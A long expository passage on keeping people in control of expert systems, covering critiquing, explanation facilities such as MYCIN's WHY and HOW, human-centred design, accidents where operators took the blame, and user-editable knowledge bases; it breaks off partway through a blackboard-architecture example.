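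Woods proposed that designers treat the person and the machine as a joint cognitive system, which uses the knowledge of both to monitor, plan and act towards a goal. Designers would then judge the system by how well the two perform together, rather than by how often the machine is right. He gave the example, from another writer, of an engineer whose program lays out an integrated circuit but leaves five wires unconnected. The engineer has to finish the job without knowing why the program put anything where it did, and so must rethink the whole problem from the beginning. The program may therefore have saved the engineer very little work, even though it completed nearly all of the layout.

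Filtering solutions is harder than it sounds. Woods analysed it with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell good solutions from bad ones (sensitivity) from how much evidence they need before accepting or rejecting one (the response criterion). Suppose a program gives 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. Two users reject some of them and substitute their own answers, which are right two-thirds of the time. These numbers are invented:

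| | User A | User B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right recommendations accepted | 81 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Total rejected | 15 | 21 |
| Right answers among the substitutes | 10 | 14 |
| Right decisions overall | 91 | 86 |

User A does slightly better than the program alone, and User B does worse. Someone who accepted everything would get 90 right but contribute nothing. Woods cited research showing that a person and a machine together can do worse than the machine alone.

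The response criterion also depends on who will get the blame. Woods described a "responsibility/authority double-bind", in which the user is responsible for the outcome and has authority to override the machine in principle, but not really in practice. If the consequences of a wrong override would be too serious, the user may accept whatever the machine produces. Other users find grounds for always rejecting its output. Woods pointed out that people who refer a problem to a human specialist generally hand over both authority and responsibility. With an expert system, the authority may pass to the machine while the responsibility stays with the person.

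Woods admitted that very little was known about how well people filter another decision maker's solutions, or how much expertise they need to do it. He later co-wrote *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine* (Roth, Bennett and Woods, 1987), a study of technicians who used an expert system for troubleshooting.

He did have some evidence on what makes advice useful. In studies of people seeking help with computing at universities, the adviser controlled most of the unsatisfactory sessions. The adviser asked for particular facts, thought for a while and announced a solution, usually to a narrower problem than the person really had. In the better sessions, the two worked out the problem together. Human advisers can do this because they can discuss side effects and what would happen if something changed. A program that only delivers answers can't help someone work out the problem, however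 good its answers are.

### Who directs the consultation

ONCOCIN, a Stanford program that helped manage cancer patients according to set treatment protocols, shows how a machine can direct a consultation even when the physician can refuse its plan. The program compared the physician's treatment plan with its own, which served as the standard for judging the physician's. Its designers had already decided that the consultation would be about which treatment the protocol called for.

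QMR (Quick Medical Reference) was developed from INTERNIST-1, a program designed to diagnose diseases in general internal medicine. QMR supported the physician's analysis instead of taking over the problem. A physician could look up the findings that go with a disease, or ask which diseases might explain several findings together, and then stop there.

QMR left the physician with more of the decision and more of the work. It was most useful to someone who knew what to look up, so it suited a puzzled specialist better than a beginner who had overlooked the important symptom. ONCOCIN's narrower approach made sense for protocols, where the task is well defined and consistency matters. But when a patient doesn't fit the protocol, the physician has to recognise that the program is addressing the wrong question.

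Gorayska and Cox (1992), in *Expert systems as extensions of the human mind*, blamed the small impact of expert systems on the assumption that the system needs to acquire information and control the interaction. They proposed that the user should instead acquire information from the system and control the interaction.

Critiquing is another way to keep the decision with the person. The physician forms a plan first, and the program comments on it. ATTENDING, which Perry Miller described in 1983, did this for anaesthesia. Woods considered critiquing promising and listed the kinds of comment that help: a warning that the plan lacks a prerequisite, a reminder of relevant information, a report of possible side effects, and a reminder of what to do afterwards.

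In McCarthy's cholera case, MYCIN recommended only an antibiotic. If the physician had written the plan first, it would probably have included fluids, because anyone treating cholera would think about the diarrhoea. A program with MYCIN's knowledge could then have commented on the antibiotic. It could not have reminded a physician who forgot the fluids, so critiquing doesn't make up for missing knowledge. But critiquing starts with a plan from someone who can consider what the designers left out, the ability Thompson thought special-purpose machines lacked.

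Critiquing also gives the physician practice in making decisions, but it takes time. Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. A critic that comments on everything could have the same effect. ONCOCIN's designers avoided some of this extra work by making it interrupt only over significant differences, but someone had to decide what counted as significant.

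### Cooley's human-centred systems

Mike Cooley of the Greater London Enterprise Board thought the usual way of designing systems would take control from skilled people, whatever the designers intended. In *Human Centred Systems*, Cooley (1987) blamed the habit of treating human judgement as a source of uncertainty. A designer who thinks this way will minimise human intervention. Cooley argued that people's ability to handle uncertainty makes a system more robust.

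He compared computer-aided design to Taylorism, the method of factory management in which managers do the planning and tell workers exactly what to do. HARNESS, a program for architects, let them arrange predetermined building elements around a communication route but not design new elements. Architects at a local authority reported that colleagues who had used such systems for two or three years had trouble finding ordinary design work, because employers thought they had lost their skills. This evidence is anecdotal, but the loss is of the kind that concerned Bainbridge.

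Cooley's objection also applies to Fischer and Herczeg's list. He argued that designers cannot divide their work into a creative part for the person and a routine part for the machine, because they move between calculation and judgement in ways nobody has managed to specify. Giving people only the creative part could also exhaust them. He cited experiments in which engineers' design efficiency at a screen fell by 30 to 40% in the first hour and by 70 to 80% in the second. Such a steep fall seems unlikely to have been typical of all screen work.

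His best example of an alternative is a way of programming a lathe. With conventional numerical control, a programmer describes the part in symbolic commands and the machine cuts it, so nobody needs a skilled turner. In the alternative, the turner sees the workpiece and the cutting tool on a screen and guides the tool with a crank or joystick. The computer turns these movements into instructions for the machine. The cutting is automatic in both cases, but in the second, someone who knows how to cut metal creates the program and keeps practising that skill.

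Cooley's group was also working on a medical expert system for general practitioners. It was meant to show the assumptions in its database and offer the doctor and patient a range of treatments. Cooley hoped this would avoid the idea of "the one best way" and make them discuss the choice. Of the systems here, this one did the most to provide an alternative, since a doctor who sees one recommendation can only accept or reject it. The designers put the facts of the field in a rule-based core and left intuition and tacit knowledge (what people know but can't easily put into words) to the system's users.

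These projects were at an early stage, and Cooley had no results showing that human-centred systems performed better. He attributed large companies' lack of interest to politics rather than technology. He may be partly right, but a company could also prefer ordinary numerical control because it is cheaper to run without skilled turners. Cooley wanted workers to keep their skills for the sake of their dignity and their influence at work. Someone who cares only about output would need evidence that skilled control prevents enough failures to pay for itself.

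### Whether more control means less automation

All these proposals face the objection that people can have more control only by giving up some automation. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank published a list of ten levels, from full human control to full computer autonomy, and many designers treated it as a single scale. On that scale, making physicians plan first or letting operators run a plant by hand is a step backwards.

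Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, replied in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that human control and automation are separate dimensions, and that a design can be high or low on either. A surgical robot is high on both, since the surgeon directs it and the automation makes the cuts more precise. An airbag is highly automatic and gives the driver no control, because there is no time for any. Playing the piano requires much human control and little automation, and a mousetrap has little of either.

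Cooley's lathe fits this reply well. The turner decides how to cut the part and the machine cuts it, so the machine can do more without the turner deciding less. The reply is less convincing when the decision itself is to be automated. If a program chooses the treatment and nobody reviews it, the physician doesn't control that choice, however many settings the program has. A designer can divide the decision, automating the search for drug interactions and leaving the final choice to the physician, which is roughly what critiquing does. Even then, keeping people in control may make the system slower, because they need time to think.

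Shneiderman accepts that some tasks belong at the extremes of automation or human control. Pacemakers and anti-lock brakes must act faster than anyone can intervene, so he asks for very careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. He also warns against both excessive human control and excessive automation. Aircraft designers sensibly prevent pilots from engaging reverse thrust until the landing gear registers that the plane is on the ground. His example of excessive automation is MCAS, a flight control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed. MCAS relied on a single sensor. Its designers believed that it could not fail, left it out of the user manual and didn't train pilots to override it. The pilots therefore had no reason to know about the system, though they were legally in charge of the aircraft.

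### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish studied what happens after accidents in which the human operators had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that an operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the reputation of the technology and of the people behind it.

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. The presidential commission also found systemic problems, but wrote that the accident would have been minor without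 the human failures. The operators had the authority to intervene and used it, but they didn't know the state of the reactor.

The pilots of Air France Flight 447 lacked a reliable stall warning and extensive practice in flying by hand. In 2009 ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the crew. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. The nose rose so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died, four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. The two junior pilots had done most of their flying in highly automated Airbuses, where they mainly monitored the systems. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors,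 but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

Elish says that certification rules reinforced the tendency to blame the crew. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the handover goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does. Laws that require human oversight of a system could have the same effect if they put a person in charge without giving them control.

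Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. A software error made it appear to technicians that the machine had not delivered a dose when it had. Newspapers blamed the computer, and patients and families sued the manufacturer. Elish suggests that the technicians weren't blamed partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiries, and partly because they could tell that something was wrong only when patients reported pain.

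She was writing about public perceptions in America, not legal liability, and she chose a few famous accidents, so her study can't show how often operators take undeserved blame. She also doesn't claim that the operators are innocent. She notes that automation has made flying much safer overall, and the Flight 447 crew did make a mistake they should have been able to correct.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Video showed the safety driver looking down shortly before the crash, and the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault. Investigators then reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. The safety driver could have watched the road, and is responsible for not doing so. But Uber had assigned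 her to watch for rare failures, which Bainbridge had called humanly impossible to do for long, and had turned off a system that would probably have stopped the car.

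## How a system explains its reasoning, and what the explanation shows

People who depend on a large computer system they can't understand have little choice but to trust it. Ronni Rosenberg (1980) made this the subject of her master's thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, which Joseph Weizenbaum supervised at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. (She is not the Rosenberg who quoted Weizenbaum's book in 1988.) She wrote about large systems in general, such as those for airline reservations and military command, rather than expert systems. Few users had time to check the output by hand, so they could redo the job themselves or accept the result. Asking the makers didn't help much either, because so many people had worked on the typical large system over the years that it had no identifiable authors.

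Rosenberg argued that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on what someone wants to do with it and on the standard they apply, so incomprehensibility is not a property of the system as colour is of an orange. A reservation system might be clear to the clerks who use it every day but not to the analysts who have to modify it. Calling a system transparent therefore means little unless we say for whom and for what purpose.

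She also distinguished two ways of understanding a system. One is to follow its operations step by step. The other is to have a theory of what it does, which users can check its output against. MACSYMA, a program for solving calculus problems, was far too large for most users to follow, but they knew the mathematics, so they could show when an answer was wrong.

Many systems have no such theory behind them. When Bank of America designed a computer system in the late 1960s, the designers found that no complete set of banking rules existed, because staff had handled unusual transactions case by case. The bank had to establish rules for the computer, which changed how the bank made decisions. Someone who suspects that such a system has made a mistake may have nothing to compare it with except the system itself.

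Rosenberg considered technical remedies, such as structured programming and proofs of correctness, but thought they mostly made programs clearer and left open whether anyone had understood the problem the program was meant to solve. She recommended more criticism of technology and a stronger sense of individual responsibility, which are hard to turn into a design. MYCIN's designers, by contrast, designed the program so that users could follow it step by step.

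### WHY and HOW

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed the current rule in LISP, MYCIN's programming language. The team then realised that displaying the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a physician. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter of the team's 1984 book, Randall Davis later turned RULE into a command called WHY and added another called HOW.

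MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands both use a record that the program builds during the consultation. Scott, Clancey and colleagues call this record the history tree in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Each node in the tree is a goal, such as finding the identity of an organism. The node records whether the program asked the user or tried rules, which rules succeeded, and why the others failed. When a rule needs a fact the program doesn't have, finding that fact becomes a new goal one level down. WHY moves up the tree from a question to the goal it serves, and HOW moves down from a conclusion to the rules and answers used to reach it.

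In an example from Scott and colleagues, MYCIN's 15th question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. If the physician types WHY, the program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists what it has already established, including the organism's shape and its reaction to a laboratory stain. Then it prints the rest of the rule: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism is one of the enterobacteria. If the physician types WHY again, the program moves up a level in its reasoning and replies that it will use the category to identify the organism.

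The physician can use HOW on any item in these replies. For one finding, the program displays the rule that produced it. For the reaction to the stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question. This reply is useful because it shows the physician that the conclusion depends on something they typed.

MYCIN could print any rule in English because its designers built all the rules from a library of 60 standard components, each with a template for translating it. A new rule needed no separate description if it used the same components. The printed rule therefore matched the rule the program had used, whereas a description in a manual might not. Ordinary program code was harder to explain. The procedure for choosing drugs was originally written in LISP, and William Clancey worked on turning it into rules so that the explanation commands could explain it too.

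After a consultation, the physician could also type questions in English. The program looked up the words in a dictionary of about 1,400 entries, compared the question with about 50 patterns, and passed it to a routine for that type of question. The physician could ask what the program had concluded, how it knew, how it had used a fact, why it hadn't asked about something, or what a particular rule had contributed. If asked why it had ruled something out, the program reported what had stopped the relevant rules from applying.

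The language processing was crude, and each question had to name its subject in full. To find out whether two organisms were the same, the user had to ask about each one and compare the answers.

### An example with numbers

Here are the two simplified rules about streptococci again, with a third rule and some invented numbers added:

- Rule 1: If the bacteria are round and grow in chains, then there is evidence (0.7) that they are streptococci.
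- Rule 2: If the bacteria are streptococci, then penicillin is a candidate drug.
- Rule 3: If the infection began in the throat, then there is evidence (0.4) that the bacteria are streptococci.

The numbers are certainty factors. A rule's certainty factor measures how strongly we would believe its conclusion if its conditions were definitely true. Users could also attach a certainty to their own answers. Suppose the physician is sure that the bacteria are round, but only 0.8 certain that they grow in chains. MYCIN took the certainty of the weakest condition and multiplied it by the strength of the rule:

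0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

The physician is certain that the infection began in the throat, so Rule 3 contributes its full 0.4. Simply adding the two would give 0.96, and one more rule could take the total above 1. MYCIN instead let each new piece of supporting evidence close part of the gap between the current total and complete certainty. The gap here is 0.44, and Rule 3 closes 40% of it:

0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.736

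The result is the same whichever rule comes first. The two commands would then print roughly the following:

| Command | Output |
| --- | --- |
| WHY, when the program asks where the infection began | This will help to determine whether the bacteria are streptococci. If the infection began in the throat, there is evidence (0.4) that they are [Rule 3]. |
| WHY, a second time | This will help to determine whether penicillin is a candidate drug [Rule 2]. |
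| HOW, about the identity of the bacteria | Rule 1 gave evidence of 0.56 for streptococci. Rule 3 raised the total to 0.736. |
| HOW, about the chains | You said so (0.8). |

A physician can use this to check the conclusion. If the slide was poor and the answer about the chains should have been 0.3, Rule 1 contributes only 0.21 and the total falls to 0.526. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on one microscope observation, and the physician can ask for another slide.

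But the output doesn't help the physician judge whether 0.7 was the right strength for Rule 1. The formula also treats the two rules as separate pieces of evidence. If the physician was inclined to see chains because the patient had a sore throat, the program has counted the sore throat twice, and HOW would print the same explanation whether or not this had happened.

### What the rules leave out

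Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975 and in April wrote an essay about why one of its rules was so difficult to understand, as he recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993). The rule was that the program should not prescribe tetracycline to patients under seven. It left out the reason, which is that tetracycline discolours young children's teeth.

For a mild infection, the omission hardly matters, because the physician can choose another drug. But if a six-year-old has a dangerous infection and no other drug is likely to work, saving the child's life matters far more than avoiding stained teeth. If tetracycline instead caused fatal liver damage at that age, the physician would have much more reason to follow the rule. A physician who sees only the rule doesn't know which harm it is meant to prevent, and so can't judge whether to break it.

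When Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules for teaching, he found them inadequate, even though they were good enough for diagnosis. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991), a review of explanation in knowledge-based systems, describes the reason. The expert had known why each conclusion followed from its conditions, but that knowledge was lost when the expertise was put into rules. Wallis and Shortliffe cite a rule that leads MYCIN to choose the antibiotic carbenicillin together with an aminoglycoside, another type of antibiotic. The rule does not include the fact that the two reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections. An expert would know this, but a novice might drop one of the drugs as unnecessary.

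A trace is least helpful when a rule is missing. In McCarthy's cholera case, the HOW command could have listed the rules that led to tetracycline, and all of them might have been true. No command would have revealed that the patient also needed treatment for the diarrhoea. The physician could have asked why the program had not considered something, but only if the program could represent it. Henry Thompson was most concerned about this kind of error.

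Traces can also contain too much. Southwick notes that most expert systems have extra rules for bookkeeping or efficiency, and that these appear in the explanation even though they have nothing to do with the subject. Davis's program TEIRESIAS shortened explanations by leaving out rules with high certainty factors, the ones their writers were surest of, on the assumption that users already knew them. If one of the omitted rules is wrong, the user is unlikely to find out from the explanation.

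Wallis and Shortliffe rated each concept by complexity and importance so that the program could fit its explanation to the user's expertise. This should help students, but it also means that the program shows the least of its reasoning to novices, who are the most likely to miss an error.

### Traces, strategies and models

Southwick distinguishes three kinds of explanation. His example is a program that has concluded that a clogged fuel filter made a car's engine die:

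| Kind | What it describes | Explanation of the conclusion | Knowledge it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trace | The rules the program used | You reported that the engine spluttered, which can mean that the filter is at fault. | Only the rules themselves |
| Strategic | The plan the program followed | There are three engine subsystems, and the symptoms suggested starting with the fuel system. | An explicit statement of the plan |
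| Model-based, or deep | How the thing itself works | A clogged filter stops petrol from reaching the carburettor. | A causal model of the engine |

These explanations expose different mistakes. A driver reading the trace might realise that the noise wasn't spluttering. A mechanic reading the strategic explanation learns that the program began with the fuel system, and can ask whether it ever checked the ignition. The model-based explanation helps when a rule doesn't suit the case. If this car has fuel injection instead of a carburettor, the mechanic can see that the explanation doesn't fit it as it stands.

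Clancey built strategic explanations into NEOMYCIN, a later program that stated its plan for diagnosis separately from its medical rules. If the user asks why a recent hospital stay matters, NEOMYCIN can explain that the question helps fill out the diagnosis by looking into the patient's medical history. In MYCIN, much of the plan was implicit in how the designers had arranged the rules, so the program could not explain it. But NEOMYCIN's explanations were more abstract, and its designers found that they couldn't produce useful ones just by translating its strategic rules into English.

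Most users of commercial systems got simpler explanations. Many companies sold shells, expert systems with an empty knowledge base for the customer to fill. These typically offered minor variations on WHY and HOW. A shell has to work for any subject, so it can't contain a causal model of engines or infections. Southwick reports that a researcher adapted a list of 13 question types for expert systems, and that WHY and HOW covered at most three. Users could not ask which of two options was better, or why something they expected had not happened.

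### How XPLAIN kept the reasons

William Swartout tried to keep the reasons from getting lost in the first place. A programmer usually knows why a step is necessary when writing it, but the finished program contains only the step. Swartout's system, XPLAIN, therefore wrote the program itself and kept a record of why it wrote each part. Southwick describes how it worked:

1. The designer writes a domain model, which contains facts about the subject and about what causes what.
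2. The designer writes domain principles. Each one has a goal, a rationale that links it to facts in the model, and a method for reaching the goal.
3. A module called the Writer starts from the overall goal and uses the principles to break it into smaller goals, until it reaches steps a computer can carry out. It records each decision.
4. When the finished program runs, it uses this record and the domain model to explain what it does.

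Swartout applied the method to a program that gave advice on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. One principle, slightly simplified, was to reduce the dose if the patient had a condition that increased the same danger as the drug. According to the domain model, both high blood calcium and digitalis can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. The Writer used the principle and the model to produce a step that lowers the dose when calcium is high. MYCIN could have had a rule with the same effect, but it could only have printed the rule. XPLAIN's program could also report the danger that calcium and digitalis share, so a physician could consider whether it applied to the patient.

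Generating explanations from a causal model is clearly better than showing a bare trace, but it requires a lot from the designers. They have to supply the model, and much of medicine consists of rules of thumb that work without anyone knowing exactly why. The model can also be wrong. Since the program and its explanations both come from the model, a false belief about calcium would produce a bad rule and a convincing reason for it. Users can also ask for the reason behind any reason the designers include, so the explanation has to stop somewhere.

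In the 1970s, Clancey and his colleagues thought that explaining a rule meant documenting objectively why it was correct. By 1993, Clancey described these explanations as design rationales written after the fact. They help later readers interpret why someone wrote a rule and improve the rule, but they don't prove that it is correct. They are still useful for accountability, because somebody who has to answer for a rule needs to be able to say why they wrote it.

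### Michie's human window

All these methods assume that people can understand a program's steps if they are shown them. Donald Michie, who worked on programs that learn at the University of Edinburgh, saw that this assumption could fail. Researchers normally wanted learning to make a computer's information more accurate or extensive, or cheaper or faster to deliver. Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, discussed a further requirement, that users should be able to understand the result.

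Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, had built a chess program that showed why this mattered. The program started from finished endgames and worked backwards, storing the best move for each position. A schoolchild who can square numbers easily but finds square roots difficult could use a similar method, squaring every number that might come up, writing the results in a table and looking up the roots.

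The program then played these endings perfectly, but people could make little sense of its moves. In the late 1970s it defended with a king and rook against the grandmaster Walter Browne, who had a king and queen. Browne could have won within 31 moves with perfect play, but he failed to win in 50. He won a rematch on the 50th move. If this program had a HOW command, it could only report that the table gives this move for this position. People would learn nothing from that explanation, even though it would be complete and accurate.

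A table like this uses an enormous amount of memory and hardly any calculation. A program that searches millions of possible continuations uses much less memory but an enormous amount of calculation. People can't play either way, so they can't follow a program that does. They manage with a moderate number of concepts, such as keeping the rook near the king, and a little calculation. Michie used the term "human window" for the range of programs that balance memory and calculation in a way people can follow. Van Emden and Vellino's later paper *From Chinese Room to Human Window* used the idea to suggest what a machine's representations might need to be like to count as equivalent to human thinking.

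Nobody seems to need to understand a table of chess endings that is always right. The rules of chess define the problem completely, and anyone with enough computing time can check the table against them, much as MACSYMA's users could check an integral. With reactors and patients, however, the designers may have overlooked something that matters, and a person can notice this only if the program's reasons refer to things the person knows about. Michie's requirement is therefore most important in cases like these, where Thompson's doubts about testing are strongest.

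MYCIN's individual rules probably fall within the human window, since human experts supplied them and a physician can read one in a few seconds. A conclusion that depends on dozens of rules and their certainty factors is less clearly within it. The physician could check every step and still have little idea whether the resulting advice is good.

### What explanations do to users

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* gives five reasons for wanting a system to explain itself: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. It notes that physicians are morally and legally responsible for what they do, so they must understand why a recommendation is appropriate and sometimes need persuading that it is. An explanation can serve all five purposes at once when the advice is right, but if the advice is wrong, a persuasive explanation may stop the physician from noticing. Southwick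 pointed out that some explanations only make users feel happy with a conclusion, and he proposed judging an explanation partly by whether it enables the user to refute the conclusion.

Randy Teach, an educational psychologist who joined the Stanford group in 1980, and Shortliffe surveyed physicians' attitudes to computer consultants. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, their survey of 200 physicians showed that the ability to give good explanations was the most important requirement for an acceptable system. This supported the designers' early hunch. But a survey can't show whether physicians would use explanations to catch errors or merely feel more comfortable following the advice.

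*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) reports an experiment in which 20 practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated expert system. The auditors could see three types of explanation: a trace of the reasoning, a justification of it, and an account of the system's strategy. Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's conclusions, and justifications had the greatest effect. This fits Clancey's view that a trace leaves out what people most want to know. However, the study measured changes in the auditors' belief in the conclusions, so it doesn't show that justifications would have helped them reject a wrong one.

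A more recent experiment did measure reliance on correct and incorrect answers separately. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan, Liao and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with the help of a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from a vast number of examples. Explanations made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. These explanations were supporting details that the model generated, rather than a record of its reasoning like MYCIN's, so the result may not carry over fully to expert systems.

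In Woods's terms, such explanations change people's response criterion without necessarily improving their sensitivity to errors. This can be hard to see in the overall results. The invented User B accepted 72 of 90 right recommendations, rejected 3 of 10 wrong ones and made 86 right decisions in total. Suppose that, with explanations, the same user accepts 80 of the right ones but rejects only 2 of the wrong ones. If two-thirds of the user's own substitutes are right, as before, the total rises to 88. But the user also accepts one more wrong recommendation, and if that recommendation could kill someone, avoiding it matters more than the higher total.

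Designers who want explanations to support human control therefore need to test them on wrong advice as well as right, and count how many errors users catch. Explanations are most likely to pass this test if they give users something to check against their own knowledge or an outside source. For example, "You said so" sends the physician back to the slide, and a mechanic whose car has no carburettor can tell that an explanation mentioning one doesn't fit the car.

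Checking an explanation also takes time and skill. An operator with ten seconds to open a valve can't trace the reasoning through a tree of goals, and a novice may not recognise a false reason. When operators must act quickly, explanations are probably more useful to the people who examine the rules before anyone relies on them. MYCIN's experts and engineers found explanations valuable for debugging, which was the purpose of the original RULE command.

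## Open architectures that users can inspect and change

An open architecture lets users inspect and change a system's parts, including its knowledge. MYCIN's HOW command only displayed rules. A physician who spotted a bad rule could reject the recommendation based on it but couldn't correct the rule, so the next patient might get the same bad advice.

Users may be able to inspect a system without being able to change it. Riekert's doctoral thesis at the University of Stuttgart, *Werkzeuge und Systeme zur Unterstützung des Erwerbs und der objektorientierten Modellierung* (1986), describes D&I, an information system that presented its knowledge as forms on a screen. Its designers could write-protect a field, so that users saw the value but couldn't edit it, or read-protect it, so that it didn't appear at all.

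A system can also be changeable without being inspectable. Suppose a program lets a hospital manager switch between "standard" and "cautious" advice but doesn't show how the switch affects the rules. The manager can change how the program behaves but has to guess at the effects.

### Convivial tools

Fischer and Herczeg, who also worked at Stuttgart, took their ideal from the social critic Ivan Illich. In the 1970s Illich called a tool convivial if anyone could easily use it, as often or as seldom as they liked, for a purpose they had chosen. He feared that people were losing their sense that they could shape their surroundings. Fischer and Herczeg thought this fear of being dominated lay behind much of the hostility to computers. They wanted users to be able to understand a tool's function and structure and to master it in practice, which is close to asking for both kinds of openness.

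They summed up the situation in the English phrase "Software is not soft". They defined software, from the user's point of view, as the parts of a system that the user can reshape, and hardware as the parts that nobody can modify once they are in place. By this definition, the computer systems of 1986 were almost entirely hardware to their users. Physicians could read MYCIN's rules but not edit them, so to them the rules were hardware.

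Fischer and Herczeg also had a practical reason for letting users change programs. Nobody can foresee every action and situation in an office, so a program that supports only exactly specified procedures will eventually fail to fit the work. Thompson had the same worry about specifications and concluded that machines should not act alone, while Fischer and Herczeg wanted the person who notices an omission to be able to repair it.

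They didn't expect users to master such a system at once, since drivers also have to earn a licence. They also addressed the objection that a knowledge-based system seems to take control away from the user, because it works out for itself how to solve a problem. They replied that people had never wanted this kind of control, since nobody enjoys specifying memory addresses and many drivers prefer an automatic gearbox. This argument is convincing for memory addresses but weaker for how a program weighs the evidence for a diagnosis, which a physician may well have to defend.

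One of their prototypes, PLANER, helped computer science students plan the second part of their degree. It built up a model of each student to make suitable suggestions, and the student could view and change this model at any time.

### What a user sees and edits

Riekert (1986), in *Systemkomponenten zum Wissenserwerb*, argued that users must have control over how a system works because nobody knows the requirements better than they do. In Riekert's account, the first version of office software rarely meets users' needs, and those needs change once they start using it. Users can't make the changes themselves, and revisions by programmers are slow, risky and expensive. Usually nobody makes the changes, and users adapt to an inadequate system.

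In his thesis, Riekert also gives a reason more closely tied to responsibility. People who rely on human experts give up some of their freedom to decide and are no longer fully aware of the grounds for actions they have to answer for. Riekert didn't want users to become dependent on a machine in the same way, so he required expert systems to be transparent and easy to control.

Separating the knowledge base from the inference engine makes this possible, because the knowledge is then in a form that a person can look up and alter. Riekert distinguished three kinds of knowledge and illustrated them with an insurance company:

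| Kind of knowledge | Example | Where a conventional program keeps it | Where D&I keeps it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual | A customer's report of damage to a car | Files or a database | Knowledge base |
| Conceptual | How to classify and handle a motor claim | Scattered through the program code | Knowledge base |
| Meta-knowledge | What all types of insurance have in common | The developer's head, or at best the documentation | Knowledge base |

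Most programs already let users edit facts, but users sometimes need to add new categories too. If an insurance company starts insuring private aircraft, for example, a clerk can't enter an aircraft claim until the program has a category for it. Riekert wanted an insurance specialist, rather than a programmer, to be able to add that category.

D&I stored all three kinds of knowledge in ObjTalk, a language that Christian Rathke developed at Stuttgart. ObjTalk represents each thing as an object with slots for its attributes. A slot can hold text, such as a person's title, or a reference to another object, such as the person's employer. Objects belong to classes, and each class passes its slots on to its members. The slots describe the subject in a form people can read. Objects also have methods, pieces of code that run when the object receives a message.

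D&I (short for Digester and Informant) helped clerks record news about the computer industry. Riekert's example was a newspaper item from January 1982, with the names changed. Benno Durst had taken over Hewlett-Packard's medical electronics plant from Otto Brand, who was moving to the desktop computer plant. The clerk chose "report on a person" from a menu and typed Durst's name. D&I had no record of him, so it prompted the clerk to confirm the name and created one. The clerk then filled in a form about the new job and entered Brand as the predecessor. From this, D&I found Brand's record, listed Durst as his successor and moved the job to Brand's list of former jobs. When the clerk opened Brand's form, only his new post was missing.

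Users could change the concepts with the same kind of form, without writing any code. D&I didn't cover family relationships, but Riekert explained how a user could add them. The user opens the form for the class PERSON, adds a heading for kinship, and lists "parents", "children" and "spouse" under it. On the form for "spouse", the user enters that the value must be a person and that the relation is its own inverse. From then on, if someone enters Anna as Karl's spouse, D&I also enters Karl as Anna's.

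Most earlier tools for editing a knowledge base worked with rules. Riekert objected that a rule describes how to solve a problem but leaves out the properties of the subject that make the solution work. Clancey found the same problem in MYCIN's rule about tetracycline and young children. The entry for "spouse" instead states a fact about marriage, and D&I derives the procedure from it.

D&I was only partly open in this sense. Each menu command usually had a short piece of program code behind it. Users who couldn't program could understand the most common commands, which moved them between forms, but more complex ones required a programmer. Riekert wrote that D&I showed goals rather than solutions, and he wasn't sure that its principles would work for anything other than newspaper articles. Medicine would probably have been much harder, because few relationships between symptoms and diseases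 are as tidy as marriage, which is symmetrical by definition.

### Blackboards

Editing a knowledge base changes how a system will reason, while a blackboard architecture lets people see a system's reasoning in progress. *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* (Nii, 1986) traces the design to HEARSAY-II, a speech-understanding program that evolved between 1971 and 1976. *Design and Analysis Tools for Concurrent Blackboard Systems* describes such a system as a shared data structure (the blackboard), a set of knowledge sources, and a control strategy for activating them. The program that carries out the control strategy is often called a scheduler. Each knowledge source is a separate module with one kind of expertise. Nii compared the sources to experts standing around a blackboard, reading what is on it and adding their own conclusions.

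Suppose a hardware shop has a blackboard system that takes spoken orders, and a customer asks for something that could be "four candles" or "fork handles". The numbers are invented:

1. The program writes the customer's speech on the lowest level of the blackboard as a series of sounds.
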